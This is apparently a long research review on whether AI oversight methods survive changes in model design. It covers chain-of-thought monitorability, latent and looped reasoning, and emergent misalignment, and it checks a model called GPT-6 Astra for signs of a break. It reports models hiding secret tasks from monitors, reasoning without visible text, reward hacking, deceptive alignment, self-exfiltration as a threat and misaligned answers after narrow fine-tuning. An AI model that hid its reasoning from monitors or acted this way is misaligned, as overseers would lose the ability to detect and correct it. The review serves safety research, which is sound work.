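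If a model keeps learning by changing its weights, developers could require each update to pass a gate, a set of tests run before the update takes effect. *STABLE* checks only for forgetting, but a similar gate could run safety tests. It would need to compare each new version with the original, not just with the version before it. Otherwise, a gate that allowed a loss of half a percentage point per update could let a hundred updates remove 50 points. Frequent updates would also leave time only for short tests, and an agent could lose some form of caution that the tests don't measure.

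Developers could avoid most of this by batching what their models learn and training it into the next release. They would then run their full set of tests on a fixed model, as they do now, and all copies would again have the same weights. They also have a commercial reason to do this, because running a separate model for each user is expensive. Herd's point about jobs counts against batching, since an assistant that had to wait two months to learn from a mistake would be much less useful than one that learned the same day. Developers already fill that gap with text memory, which can change a model's behavior without changing its weights, so batching would protect interpretability results better than it would protect tests of behavior.

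## Reasoning that is not written in words

People can check an agent's text memory and chain of thought because both are written in words. A transformer also needs its chain of thought to reason at length, so monitors can read some of that reasoning. They would lose this advantage if developers built models that could reason at length without writing.

### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

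A transformer's architecture limits how many calculations it can do in sequence for each token, so on hard tasks it has to use its chain of thought, which Korbak and colleagues call working memory. But whether people can understand that text depends on training, since a model could in principle give words private meanings.

Models also write out reasoning that they could have done silently. Korbak and colleagues call this a propensity to think out loud, as opposed to a necessity. Both help monitors, but a propensity is less reliable because further training can weaken it. When models exploit flaws in their reward, they often write that they are doing so, sometimes as bluntly as "Let's hack", but nobody knows how often they needed to write it out.

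The argument from necessity covers only harms that require a lot of reasoning. Korbak and colleagues say it is an open question whether the most serious harms require that much. They think many of them likely do, especially those that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection, such as a model secretly copying itself to another computer. But they expect that some dangerous actions will need little reasoning, especially as people trust AI with more high-stakes tasks.

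### Counting the steps a model can take silently

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) make the architectural argument quantitative in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They break a network's computation into elementary operations on one or two numbers, and count operations that can run at the same time as one step. Adding eight numbers, for example, takes three steps, because the network can add them in pairs, then add the four results in pairs, then add the last two. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of steps that doesn't pass through anything a person can read. For an ordinary language model, the count starts again at every token.

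Finding the shortest chain is usually intractable, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate upper bounds. For Google's Gemma 3 models, these range from 4,490 steps for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, count slightly differently and give a rough formula for a standard transformer:

depth ≈ *L* × (4 log₂ *d* + log₂ *S* + 17)

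where *L* is the number of layers, *d* is the width of the network and *S* is the length of the text. Consider a model with 100 layers, a width of 16,384 and a context of about a million tokens. Its depth is 100 × (56 + 20 + 17) = 9,300. Doubling the length of the text adds 100 steps and doubling the width adds 400, so developers can make a model much larger without making it much deeper. Sheffield and colleagues found no open model with a written chain of thought above 17,000, and depth has grown slowly in recent years.

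Other designs would change the picture for the same 100-layer model.

| Design | Longest silent path | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought, of any length | One pass through the network | 9,300 |
| Looped network that repeats all its layers four times per token | One pass × number of loops | 37,200 |
| Latent chain of 1,000 steps | One pass × number of latent steps | 9.3 million |
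| Memory that stores activations instead of text | Grows with every write to the memory | No fixed limit |

The last row also applies to agents that send each other activations. If they exchange text or keep notes in text, the depth stays at one pass.

A developer can calculate depth before training a model, while the design is still easy to change. But the result depends on what counts as readable. Sheffield and colleagues count text as readable if the model first learned to produce it by imitating material people can understand, and if developers haven't added new kinds of output or taught the model to treat its tokens as another kind of data. Text still counts as readable after ordinary reinforcement learning, even if the training turns the chain of thought into gibberish. A low depth therefore shows that long reasoning passes through tokens, but people may be unable to follow it.

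A high depth can also be misleading. The open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro has a high depth because it includes a long sequence of operations that do very little work. Sheffield and colleagues consider this a flaw in their definition. But they find the high depth of another open model, Kimi-K3, somewhat concerning because it comes from a new type of layer.

### Coconut

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) describes Coconut, a method for building a model that can reason without words. A language model normally chooses each token from its last hidden state, a long list of numbers it computes at the end of each pass. With Coconut, the model skips that choice and takes the hidden state as its next input. After a fixed number of these "continuous thoughts", it goes back to writing.

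The team started with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and trained it on problems with written solutions. In each stage of training, they replaced one more written step with continuous thoughts, until no written steps remained. They tested the model on GSM8k, a set of grade-school math problems, and on ProsQA, which requires finding a path through a network of made-up categories.

| Training method | GSM8k | Tokens or thoughts per GSM8k problem | ProsQA |
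|---|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | 42.9% | 25.0 | 77.5% |
| Answer only | 16.5% | 2.2 | 76.7% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 8.2 | 97.0% |
| The same stages, but without continuous thoughts | 21.6% | 2.3 | 95.5% |
| Continuous thoughts, but without the stages | 14.4% | 8.2 | 76.1% |

Continuous thoughts clearly helped on the math problems, but written reasoning was still better. Coconut beat written reasoning on ProsQA, but a model trained in the same stages without continuous thoughts did almost as well, so most of the gain seems to come from the training schedule.

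A continuous thought can hold several possible next steps at once, whereas a written step usually commits to one. Hao and colleagues compare this to a search that explores several paths in parallel. In one ProsQA problem, Coconut at first gave the most weight, 0.33, to one branch, but then gave 0.87 to an option on a different branch.

Training Coconut is slow because each continuous thought depends on the one before, so a problem with six of them takes seven passes in sequence. In ordinary training, the network can process all the words of a text together because they are known in advance. Coconut also needed written reasoning to learn from. Without the training stages that used it, Coconut did no better than a model that answered immediately.

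Related methods differ in what they feed back. *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (2026) describes Soft Thinking as using a weighted blend of the likely next tokens, and SoftCoT as getting its latent thoughts from a small assistant model. Developers can also train an ordinary model to skip written steps and answer directly. According to *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), such a model has the same limit as one that never learned to write out its reasoning, because it still answers in a single pass that it can't extend, although it may do more within that pass.

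### Networks that loop

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, run part of the network repeatedly. Their model has two layers that read the input, four that form a loop and two that produce the next token. With 32 loops, these eight layers perform 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers of computation. Users can choose more loops for harder problems.

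The first two attempts at full-scale training failed. In one, the model's internal states became the same for every token. In the other, the model learned to ignore the result of the previous loop, so 32 loops were no better than one. The third attempt produced a model with 3.5 billion weights, trained on about 800 billion tokens. It scored zero on GSM8k with one loop and between 35 and 42 percent with 32 loops, depending on how strictly the test matched answers. The prompt included worked examples, so the model was probably combining loops with written steps. It scored far higher than OLMo-7B, an early fully open model with twice as many weights. OLMo-7B's successor, OLMo 2, scored much higher still, at 62 to 66 percent.

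Because of the loops, training took about as much computation as it would for an ordinary model with 32 billion weights. Geiping and colleagues also trained a version that went through the loop only once. After 180 billion tokens, it scored about 2 percent on GSM8k, compared with 9 to 10 percent for the looped version. But the looped version used far more computation per token, so this doesn't show that looping is a better use of computation than a larger network.

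In *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026), Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis compared looped and ordinary models by training 116 small models that all used 20 layers' worth of compute per token. The looped models repeated some of those layers. Running a block of layers *r* times was equivalent to having about *r*^0.46 separate blocks, so four loops counted as about 1.9 blocks but used as much compute as four. A looped model with 410 million weights performed like an ordinary one with 580 million, but took as much compute to train as one with a billion.

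Looping uses computation inefficiently by that measure, but developers care about more than prediction error. Schwethelm and colleagues cite earlier comparisons using equal computation in which looped models knew fewer facts but matched or beat ordinary models on reasoning tests. A better connection between loops also raised the exponent from 0.46 to 0.65, which makes four loops equivalent to about 2.5 blocks. *Parcae* (2026) finds that when the number of weights is fixed, it helps to increase loops and training data together, although adding loops after training brings diminishing returns. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes the effect of extra loops as unreliable, especially in the Ouro family of looped models. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) notes that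 research on dividing computation between loops and data hasn't shown that looped models outperform ordinary transformers when developers can also choose the model's size.

None of this evidence comes from models near the frontier. The largest run by Schwethelm and colleagues used about 4 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly 50,000 times less than GPT-4. Looping may become more or less attractive at frontier scale, and the companies that could test this don't usually publish such results.

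### How much models can do without writing

Depth limits what a model can do without writing out its reasoning, but we can't tell from depth alone which tasks fit within that limit. Nine thousand steps might be far too few to plan a cyberattack, or they might be plenty. If widely believed conjectures are true, shallow circuits can't solve some planning problems, but these theoretical results describe what happens as problems grow without bound, so they don't give a threshold for a particular model.

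Many familiar tests need no written reasoning. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) limited three small models to 32 tokens per answer, and they still scored between 68 and 95 percent on multiple-choice tests of general knowledge and school science. This wasn't a strict test of a single pass, because 32 tokens allow 32 passes. Still, a clean chain of thought on such questions is little evidence of how the model reached its answer.

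Time would be a more useful unit. *Think Fast*, a June 2026 paper by Gould, Ward and colleagues, estimates time horizons for frontier models that answer without a chain of thought. Like METR's time horizons, these describe the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. Suppose that planning an act of sabotage takes a skilled person several days, and that without a chain of thought a model can do only tasks that take a person a few minutes. The model would then probably have to write down part of its plan. If it could do tasks that take days without writing anything down, a monitor could no longer count on seeing part of the plan. The comparison is rough, because a task that takes a person a long time may consist of many short pieces that a network can do in parallel.

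The safety cases described in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* need evidence of this sort, because they have to show that a model can't cause a catastrophe with the reasoning it does in single forward passes.

### Measuring whether the text can be trusted

Even when a model has to reason in writing, a monitor needs to know how much the text reveals. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe three kinds of test that Guan and colleagues developed. In the first, researchers change something in the prompt and check whether a reader of the chain of thought can tell. In the second, the reader tries to identify the steps that led to a correct answer. In the third, the reader predicts some property of the model's response. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* offers proxies that need fewer resources, in which another language model rates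 how easy the text is to follow and how much of the necessary reasoning it contains. A chain of thought could get high ratings on both and still leave out a bad motive.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also cite two studies in which researchers chose tasks that models could do well only by writing out their reasoning, then tested whether the models could hide something from a monitor while still doing the task. The models struggled. This is the best support for the argument from necessity, because the models needed the text to do the tasks well. However, the evidence applies to the models of 2025, and Sheffield and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is substantially less monitorable than its predecessors', for reasons that remain unclear.

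### What could end monitorability

In their 2025 position paper, Korbak and colleagues name four developments that could make a chain of thought less informative, only one of which requires a new architecture.

Scaling up reinforcement learning could make the chain of thought drift away from ordinary language, since rewarding correct answers does nothing to keep the reasoning legible. Developers could also train the chain of thought directly, for example to be shorter or to avoid offensive content, which might make it reflect the model's real reasoning less faithfully. Training the final answers to look good could have a similar effect, because the same weights produce both the answers and the reasoning. Finally, a switch to latent reasoning could remove the need to put any thoughts into words.

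The first three are easier to reverse than a latent design. A developer who notices the text getting worse can return to an earlier version of the model and change the training. With a latent design, the developer would have to give up the architecture, probably after paying for a full pretraining run.

Korbak and colleagues think supervising a model's chain of thought might improve its alignment enough to justify some loss of monitorability. They also warn that monitoring can create a false sense of safety, since harmless-looking text is weak evidence when a model can do the task without writing out its reasoning.

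### Whether developers will keep reasoning in words

Latent reasoning is commercially attractive. Coconut used a third as many steps as written reasoning on the math problems, and users have to wait for a model's reasoning and pay for it. Geiping and colleagues add that their design needs less memory, less communication between chips and no special examples of worked reasoning.

For now, the technical reasons to keep models reasoning in words look stronger than the reasons to switch. Developers can get more serial computation by having the model generate more tokens, without changing the network, and they can train written reasoning efficiently. Reading it also helps them find out why a model failed or whether a test was broken. These advantages might not last if a latent reasoning method worked well at scale. A company that found such a method could gain a lead over its competitors, while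 the harm from losing oversight would fall partly on everyone else.

The change might also come in small steps. A developer who replaced 120 layers with 60 layers run twice would have about the same depth as before, but could later increase the number of loops. Sheffield and colleagues point out that just doubling a model's depth would equal years of growth at the usual pace. They are more worried about designs such as the full-bandwidth transformer, proposed in August 2026, which can pass hidden states across its whole context.

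Developers have promised little. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed the 2025 position paper, but as individuals. The paper recommends that developers measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. Sheffield and colleagues also ask companies to report the depth of their models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that the depth of its current frontier models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, but this doesn't commit the company to anything in its next model. A limit on depth would make a good commitment, because an auditor could check it from the design before training began. Developers would also have to test the text itself, since a model can stay within the limit and still write gibberish.

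### Which research would survive

If frontier models moved most of their reasoning into hidden states, chain-of-thought monitors would have little to read, and safety cases based on them would fail. Research on which kinds of training keep written reasoning honest would also lose most of its use. Monitors could still check the messages agents send in text, the code they write and the actions they take, but would often detect a plan only after the model had begun to carry it out. Measures that limit an untrusted model's access to computers would work as before.

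Interpretability would become much more important, because it already studies activations. Latent reasoning may even give it a convenient target, a short series of states that carry the reasoning from one step to the next. When Hao and colleagues translated Coconut's first continuous thought back into words, they often got intermediate values from the calculation. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) studies the causal structure of the latent steps in Coconut and a related method, CODI. CODI trains a model's hidden states to match those of a model that reasons in writing. These experiments used models with at most about four billion weights. Both methods also learn from written reasoning, which may make their hidden states unusually easy to decode. A model that developed its own latent reasoning through reinforcement learning might be much harder to understand.

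Researchers could also train a second model to translate hidden reasoning into text, as the roadmap for safety cases suggests. A translation would be weaker evidence than a chain of thought, because a transformer has to use the text it writes to finish a long task, while a latent model would work the same way even if its translation were wrong or incomplete. Researchers would need an independent way to check the translator, but Korbak and colleagues thought in 2025 that interpretability needed further breakthroughs before researchers could rely on it to oversee language model agents.

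## Whether safety findings carry over to a different kind of system

Safety research that doesn't depend on written reasoning might still apply to a different kind of system. Researchers say that a finding, method or skill transfers when it was developed on one kind of system and also works on another. This has happened at least once on a large scale, when a method that researchers tested on simulated robots and Atari games in 2017 later became a standard way to train chatbots.

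### Learning a reward from comparisons

It isn't clear how to write a reward function for a task such as scrambling an egg. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used people's judgments instead. A person watches two clips of an agent's behavior, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one. A neural network called a reward model learns to predict these choices. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the agent to earn as much predicted reward as possible, and the agent's new behavior provides more clips to compare.

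The reward model gives every moment a score. If the scores in two clips add up to *R*₁ and *R*₂, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first clip is

exp(*R*₁) / (exp(*R*₁) + exp(*R*₂)).

If the reward model gives two options equal totals, the predicted chance that a person chooses either one is 50 percent. A lead of 2 raises the chance for the higher-scoring option to 88 percent. Training adjusts the reward model so that the choices people made become more probable. Because people make mistakes, the team assumed that one answer in ten was random, which lowers the 88 percent to 84.

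On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained on the real reward. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed. In the driving game Enduro, human feedback worked better than the game's own score because people rewarded any progress toward passing other cars. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level. The team also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, a task with no ready-made reward, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time. People judged less than 1 percent of what the agents did.

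Learning from human feedback is now a standard safety measure for language models, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026). The basic idea carried over almost unchanged. People compare two answers instead of two clips, and training makes the model's output more like the answers they prefer. This helps with chatbots, as it did with backflips, because people can recognize good behavior that they couldn't describe in a formula.

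One of the method's problems also carried over to language models. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the reward model learned only part of what people wanted, and the agents exploited the gaps. One Pong agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so its volleys went on for a long time. Similarly, when developers optimize a language model strongly against a reward model, it can produce nonsense that scores well.

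Other parts of the method had to change. The 2017 agents began with random behavior and learned all their skills from reward. A chatbot has most of its skills before anyone compares its answers, so developers had to find ways to improve its conduct without damaging those skills. One solution is to penalize the chatbot for moving too far from the pretrained model. Developers can also skip the separate reward model and train directly on pairs of better and worse answers, as the Olmo 3 team did. Judging has also become harder. The 2017 contractors compared two clips in three to five seconds, but comparing two long answers about medicine may take an expert.

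Both kinds of system are prosaic in Christiano's sense, so this success doesn't show that the method would still work after a larger change. The harder problem of knowing a model's motives also remains in both. Barez and colleagues warn that learning from feedback isn't robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training to hide other goals.

### A theory that found less use

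Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2016, seems to have had much less influence on how developers train language models. It describes a game in which a person and a robot both try to maximize the person's reward, but only the person knows what that reward is, so the robot has to infer it from the person's actions. Christiano and colleagues describe their method as a special case in which the person can only state preferences.

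Developers widely adopted the special case, but the full game doesn't appear, for example, in any of the training stages the Olmo 3 team published. Pretraining is probably part of the reason, since a pretrained language model already contains a great deal of information about what people want and can follow plain instructions.

The theory could become useful again if AI changed in a different direction. The robot in this game is very close to the idealized agent that Filan described to Albanie, which is uncertain about its reward and learns it from its overseers. Safety work that goes unused after one change in AI may therefore become useful after another. These two cases don't show how often safety work stays useful when AI changes, though, since reward learning is famous largely because it did.

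### Interpretability tools outside the transformer

A transformer can access all the earlier text in its context, whereas a recurrent network carries forward a fixed-size summary, called its state, and updates it with each token. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tried three interpretability tools made for transformers on two recurrent designs, Mamba and RWKV, in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*

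One tool was steering, in which researchers calculate the average difference between a model's activations on examples of a behavior and on examples of its opposite, then add that difference to the activations while the model runs. Steering changed the probability of a behavior by at most 0.15 in a Mamba model with 2.8 billion weights, and by at most 0.2 in a transformer of about the same size trained on the same dataset. It had little or no effect on some behaviors, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). In a larger RWKV model, steering was weaker for some behaviors than in the transformer Llama 2, but more consistent. The team could also steer the recurrent models by changing their state, which isn't possible with ordinary transformers.

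The tuned lens, which shows what a model would predict if it stopped at an intermediate layer, worked much as it does in transformers. It needs only a residual stream, and both designs have one.

The result most relevant to safety came from a test of concealed knowledge. Paulo and colleagues trained Mamba models to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and incorrectly when it mentioned Bob. They then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, on easy questions with Alice. On hard questions with Bob, the probes still distinguished right answers from wrong ones, scoring above 70 percent on a measure where guessing gives 50. The same method worked on the comparable transformer. This is encouraging, but the researchers had trained the models to make these errors in response to a single word, and deception that a model learned by itself might be much harder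 to detect.

Barez and colleagues report that by November 2026 researchers had adapted steering, the tuned lens, knowledge editing and some circuit analysis to recurrent or vision-language models, with varying success. Most interpretability research still concerns transformers, and every other design brings its own difficulties.

| Design | Why transformer methods may not work directly |
|---|---|
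| Convolutional networks, used for images | They have no attention layers, so descriptions of transformer circuits don't fit them |
| Recurrent networks | Researchers have to trace causes through a state that changes with every token |
| Diffusion language models | They fill in several tokens at a time, but many studies use the next token as the sign of a behavior |
| Transformers with mixture-of-experts layers, which use only some of their parts for each input | Changing one activation can change which parts the network uses later, so it is hard to tell what caused an effect |

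Many language models already have mixture-of-experts layers, so interpretability methods can fail even when developers keep the transformer. These failures may also be hard to notice because, as Barez and colleagues point out, a steering method that stops working produces no error message. Anyone who applies an old tool to a new system therefore has to show again that it works.

### Emergent misalignment in different models

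Emergent misalignment is broad misbehavior that appears after training on a narrow harmful task. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. On a set of selected questions unrelated to code, the model gave misaligned answers, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, 20 percent of the time. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. Training on secure code had no similar effect, and neither did training on the same flawed code in examples where the user asked for the flaws.

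Emergent misalignment appears in many language models. Betley and colleagues cite work that found it in Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. They also found it in a base model, so it doesn't depend on post-training. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports lower alignment scores after training on insecure code in GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and two much larger Qwen models.

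However, the effect was nearly absent in the weaker models Betley and colleagues tested, while GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about half the time. Researchers who tested only the weaker models might have concluded that narrow training was safe. A reassuring result may therefore carry over even less reliably than a worrying one.

The format of the data also matters. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, rewrote harmful medical advice as code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. Such format changes reduced misalignment by 52.5 percent on average. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, also reproduced emergent misalignment but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the data. Earlier work had suggested that a little good training quickly reverses the misalignment, but Rao, Gong and colleagues found that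 most of this recovery disappeared once they controlled for response length.

Li and colleagues found a pattern that may generalize better than any single misalignment rate. Using the model's activations from before the harmful training, they measured how far each test question was from the harmful training data. The trained model tended to give more harmful answers to questions closer to that data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73. The team averaged the scores of similar questions and reported the best layer for each combination, which makes the relationship look stronger than it would for single questions. Still, a rule that predicts where misbehavior will spread would be more useful for a new kind of system than a percentage measured on GPT-4o.

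### Whether the internal cause is the same

If similar misbehavior has the same cause inside different models, a monitor or repair built for one might work on others. The evidence for a shared cause is good within a single model but much weaker across models.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, trained three copies of a small Qwen model, one each on harmful medical, financial and extreme-sports advice. In each copy, they identified the five attention heads (separate units of the attention mechanism) most closely linked to the misalignment. Three heads were in the top five in all three copies. Replacing the output of each copy's top five heads with the original model's reduced misaligned answers from 38.9 to 22.9 percent in the medical copy, from 50.7 to 12.5 percent in the financial copy and from 41.7 to 11.1 percent in the sports copy.

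All three datasets consist of advice, which may explain part of the overlap. Li and colleagues compared misalignment directions, the average differences in activations that go with misaligned behavior. In the Olmo model they tested, the directions from medical and financial training had a similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The directions from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. When the team removed the insecure-code direction from the medically trained model to try to repair it, the model became more misaligned.

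Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, tested transfer between four families of small models. Syed trained one model from each family on the same insecure code, then counted how many of its answers to 115 questions unrelated to programming contained stray code. Subtracting a model's own misalignment direction reduced that number in all four models.

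| Model | Stray code before training | After training | After subtracting its own direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights | 4 | 70 | 32 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 4 | 83 | 32 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 4 | 49 | 28 |
| Ministral 3, 3 billion | 4 | 55 | 17 |

Syed then translated each model's direction into the activations of the other three. In six of the twelve pairings, the translated direction removed between 13 and 46 instances of stray code. Random directions of the same size, and directions at right angles to the translated one, did about as well, so the models were probably just sensitive to being disturbed. Without those controls, the study would have seemed to show that the repair works across model families.

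The behavior carried over between model families much better than the repair did. Stray code isn't the same as harm, and larger models might have more in common. But all four models are transformers that learned from text, so they differ much less from each other than a language model would from Byrnes's brain-like AGI.

### The argument for direct and indirect transfer

Supporters of research on language models argue that much of their work would help even if the first AI able to take over resembles one of the five alternatives described at the start rather than an LLM AI.

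Some work might transfer directly. Researchers could test the new system for dangerous capabilities or scheming without knowing how it works inside, and reuse the software that runs those tests. They could also repeat experiments, such as giving the new system a hidden objective to make it a model organism, or putting it in environments where it can cheat and seeing how its behavior changes elsewhere. Coding agents could do much of this work. A good research question might then remain useful even if its answer were different for the new system.

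Supporters also expect sparse decomposition to transfer. This interpretability method splits a network's activations into components, only a few of which are active at once. They argue mainly that a general AI, whatever its design, needs only a small part of its knowledge for any one task. A few active components are also easier to follow than thousands. And if different AIs learn similar representations of the world, researchers could translate an unfamiliar component into concepts they already understand from language models. Syed's result casts doubt on this last step, although he used only simple linear translations between small models.

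Safety findings about language models could carry over indirectly if those models help to build their successors, because a misaligned model could sabotage the work or give the successor its own goals. Besides not scheming, the model has to admit when it has failed and do its best on work that people find hard to check. Trusted language models could also monitor the new system while people decide whether to trust it.

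Supporters recognize three limits:

- Some research depends on details of language models, as work on the chain of thought does.
- A different system may generalize differently, so a test that detects sycophancy in language models might predict nothing about it.
- Better-aligned language models may also be more useful for capabilities research, which would bring the dangerous system sooner.

Some safety tests for language models would seem to need changes before they could be used on a different kind of system. V-JEPA 2-AC, for instance, takes a picture of a goal and moves a robot arm, so nobody could give it a questionnaire about its values. Even a language model can pass a test in one format and fail it in another. When Betley and colleagues asked their questions in a Python template, misalignment rose in every model trained on insecure code, including some that had seemed unaffected. Researchers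 can probably reuse a test's software more easily than they can establish that its score means the same thing on a new system.

Indirect transfer doesn't require the two systems to resemble each other, so these problems affect it less. But it does require language models to be involved in designing or monitoring the new system. If Byrnes is right that a small group will find the new method with little research, language models may have little influence on the design. They could still help as monitors, but only if the group chose to use them and the new system didn't become too capable for them too quickly.

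### The objection that a new paradigm makes earlier work obsolete

Critics of this view think most fields have a hard central problem, and that small improvements are useful mainly after someone has solved it. They accept that researchers can make steady progress in deep learning, because its central problems are already solved. But they argue that alignment's central problem is still unsolved and that current methods can't solve it, so progress on small subproblems within those methods is unlikely to carry over to whatever approach eventually works. They consider it extremely obvious that the shift to a different approach will come before superintelligence.

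One defender of incremental work replied that most productive research in any field is on small subproblems, even if an earlier breakthrough made it possible. Many people also failed to recognize that deep learning had solved its central problem, and some still may not. If breakthroughs are that hard to recognize, it can be reasonable to bet on methods that don't obviously suffice. The history of reward learning partly supports this reply, since the method began with robots and games and later mattered for chatbots. A critic could answer that it made models more helpful without solving the central problem of alignment, because people still can't verify a model's motives.

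Both sides agree that AI will eventually work very differently, but the defender doubts that the change has to come before AI can replace human researchers. If it comes later, people would need to align only the AIs that take over the research. The defender guessed that careful use of current methods could reduce the risk of handing over to superintelligence to perhaps 25 percent, or possibly much less. Developers could also keep using deep learning so that familiar safety tools still applied, even if another method worked better. Critics doubt that anyone would do this, or that it would necessarily work.

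Critics also object to handing alignment research over to AI. An AI might produce research that looks good to its users but fails on the next kind of system, and people who had studied only language models might not notice. It might also build a successor that doesn't stay aligned. Critics consider these two problems the core of aligning superintelligence, so they think people would have to solve them before they could safely hand over the work.

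This is a serious objection to indirect transfer, because it applies even if the language model is aligned. But it may set too high a standard for the first handover. People already delegate research without being able to guarantee what the researchers will eventually build. The defender suggested that people could assess an AI's reasoning and judgment without checking whether each alignment result will generalize. That seems plausible for systems slightly better than human experts, but less so when the work moves too fast for people to review, as it would in the acceleration Christiano describes.

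### Evidence that would decide between them

The experiments on Mamba tested a different architecture, but Mamba still got its abilities from human text, as transformer language models do. A more informative test would use a system that learned mainly by trial and error. For example, researchers could reward a game-playing agent for one narrow way of harming its teammates and see whether it starts to harm them in unrelated games. If it does, and the harm spreads most to situations that the agent represents as similar, findings about emergent misalignment probably apply to more than language models. If it doesn't, researchers may learn little from experiments on language models about how motives spread in other systems.

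Researchers would need to specify in advance which findings they expect to recur, and include controls like Syed's. They should also check whether a test score on the new system predicts how it behaves outside the test. The case for direct transfer would be strong if most findings recurred across several very different systems. But if the tests ran without problems and their scores didn't predict behavior, the critics would be right about a large part of current research.

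A similar experiment could test the worry about handing research over. Before each new system is trained, researchers could ask language models and human experts to predict which safety results will hold on it, then check the predictions once it is trained. Accurate predictions would suggest that people can recognize research that will outlast current methods. It would be evidence for the critics' view if the models gave convincing reasons for predictions that kept failing and the human experts couldn't tell which ones would fail.

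Someone could also take a random sample of safety papers from before 2020, to avoid picking only famous successes, and count how many contributed to the methods developers use now. Even a high proportion would only show that safety work can stay useful through a change within deep learning. The critics are mainly concerned with a larger change, so experiments on systems that don't learn from human text would be better evidence.

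## GPT-6 Astra checked for signs of departure from language models

Experiments on systems that don't learn from human text could take years. Meanwhile, researchers can check each new language model for signs that the properties they rely on are disappearing. GPT-6 Astra is a good model to check because OpenAI, ARC Prize and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) all measured it in detail. OpenAI released it in September 2026 and has since released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

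### Signs and thresholds

People can call almost any change either an ordinary upgrade or the start of a break from language models, depending on which they expect. They could avoid this by agreeing in advance on what would count as a break. The exact numbers in the thresholds proposed below are somewhat arbitrary, but outsiders could check whether the thresholds had been met if developers cooperated.

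| Sign | Measurement | Proposed threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Less monitorable reasoning | Give the model a secret extra task that it can't do without writing out its reasoning | A monitor that sees everything misses the secret task more than 5% of the time |
| Ability gained after release | Test one copy on new tasks at release and after six months of use | Use improves its score as much as the developer's next release does |
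| More reinforcement learning | Compare the computing power spent on each stage, and give the pretrained model 1,000 tries at each problem | Reinforcement learning takes over half the computing power, and the finished model regularly solves problems that the pretrained model never does |
| Dependence on surrounding software | Run the same model with minimal software and with the best available | On most benchmarks, changing the software matters more than going back to the previous model |
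| Capability jumps | Compare the model's score on Epoch's Capabilities Index with a trend line fitted to earlier models | 15 points above the line, about a year of progress |
| Group behavior | Run equal numbers of agents with and without a way to communicate | Communicating agents break rules at least twice as often |
| Success of another kind of system | Enter systems that contain no language model in tests of general office work | One of them matches the best language model on half the tasks |

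A model that crossed one of these thresholds might still be a language model, but some safety research could no longer rely on its assumptions. For instance, if agents behaved much worse in groups, testing them one at a time would no longer be enough. Astra can't test the thresholds fairly, because its results were public before they were set. Models that developers haven't trained yet would be a fairer test.

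### Less monitorable reasoning

OpenAI acknowledges in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, its July model, and gives the details in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Its main tests come from Guan and colleagues. In these tests, a monitor has to tell, for example, whether a hint influenced Astra's answer. The score is the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80 percent and clears 90 percent scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero.

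When monitors could read only the chain of thought, they did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning, mostly because Astra writes less and sometimes writes nothing. The gap narrows when both models write at length, but it remains in some tests. In two of the tests, something the researchers had added to the prompt influenced Astra's answers, but the justification in its reasoning looked independent of that addition.

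Astra also has much more control over its written reasoning. OpenAI gave models problems to solve along with an arbitrary rule for their reasoning, such as alternating capital and small letters. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the rule 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 16.1 percent for Sol and 1.7 percent for the older GPT-5.5. In one case, OpenAI told Astra to think about anything except the question, and Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk before giving the right answer.

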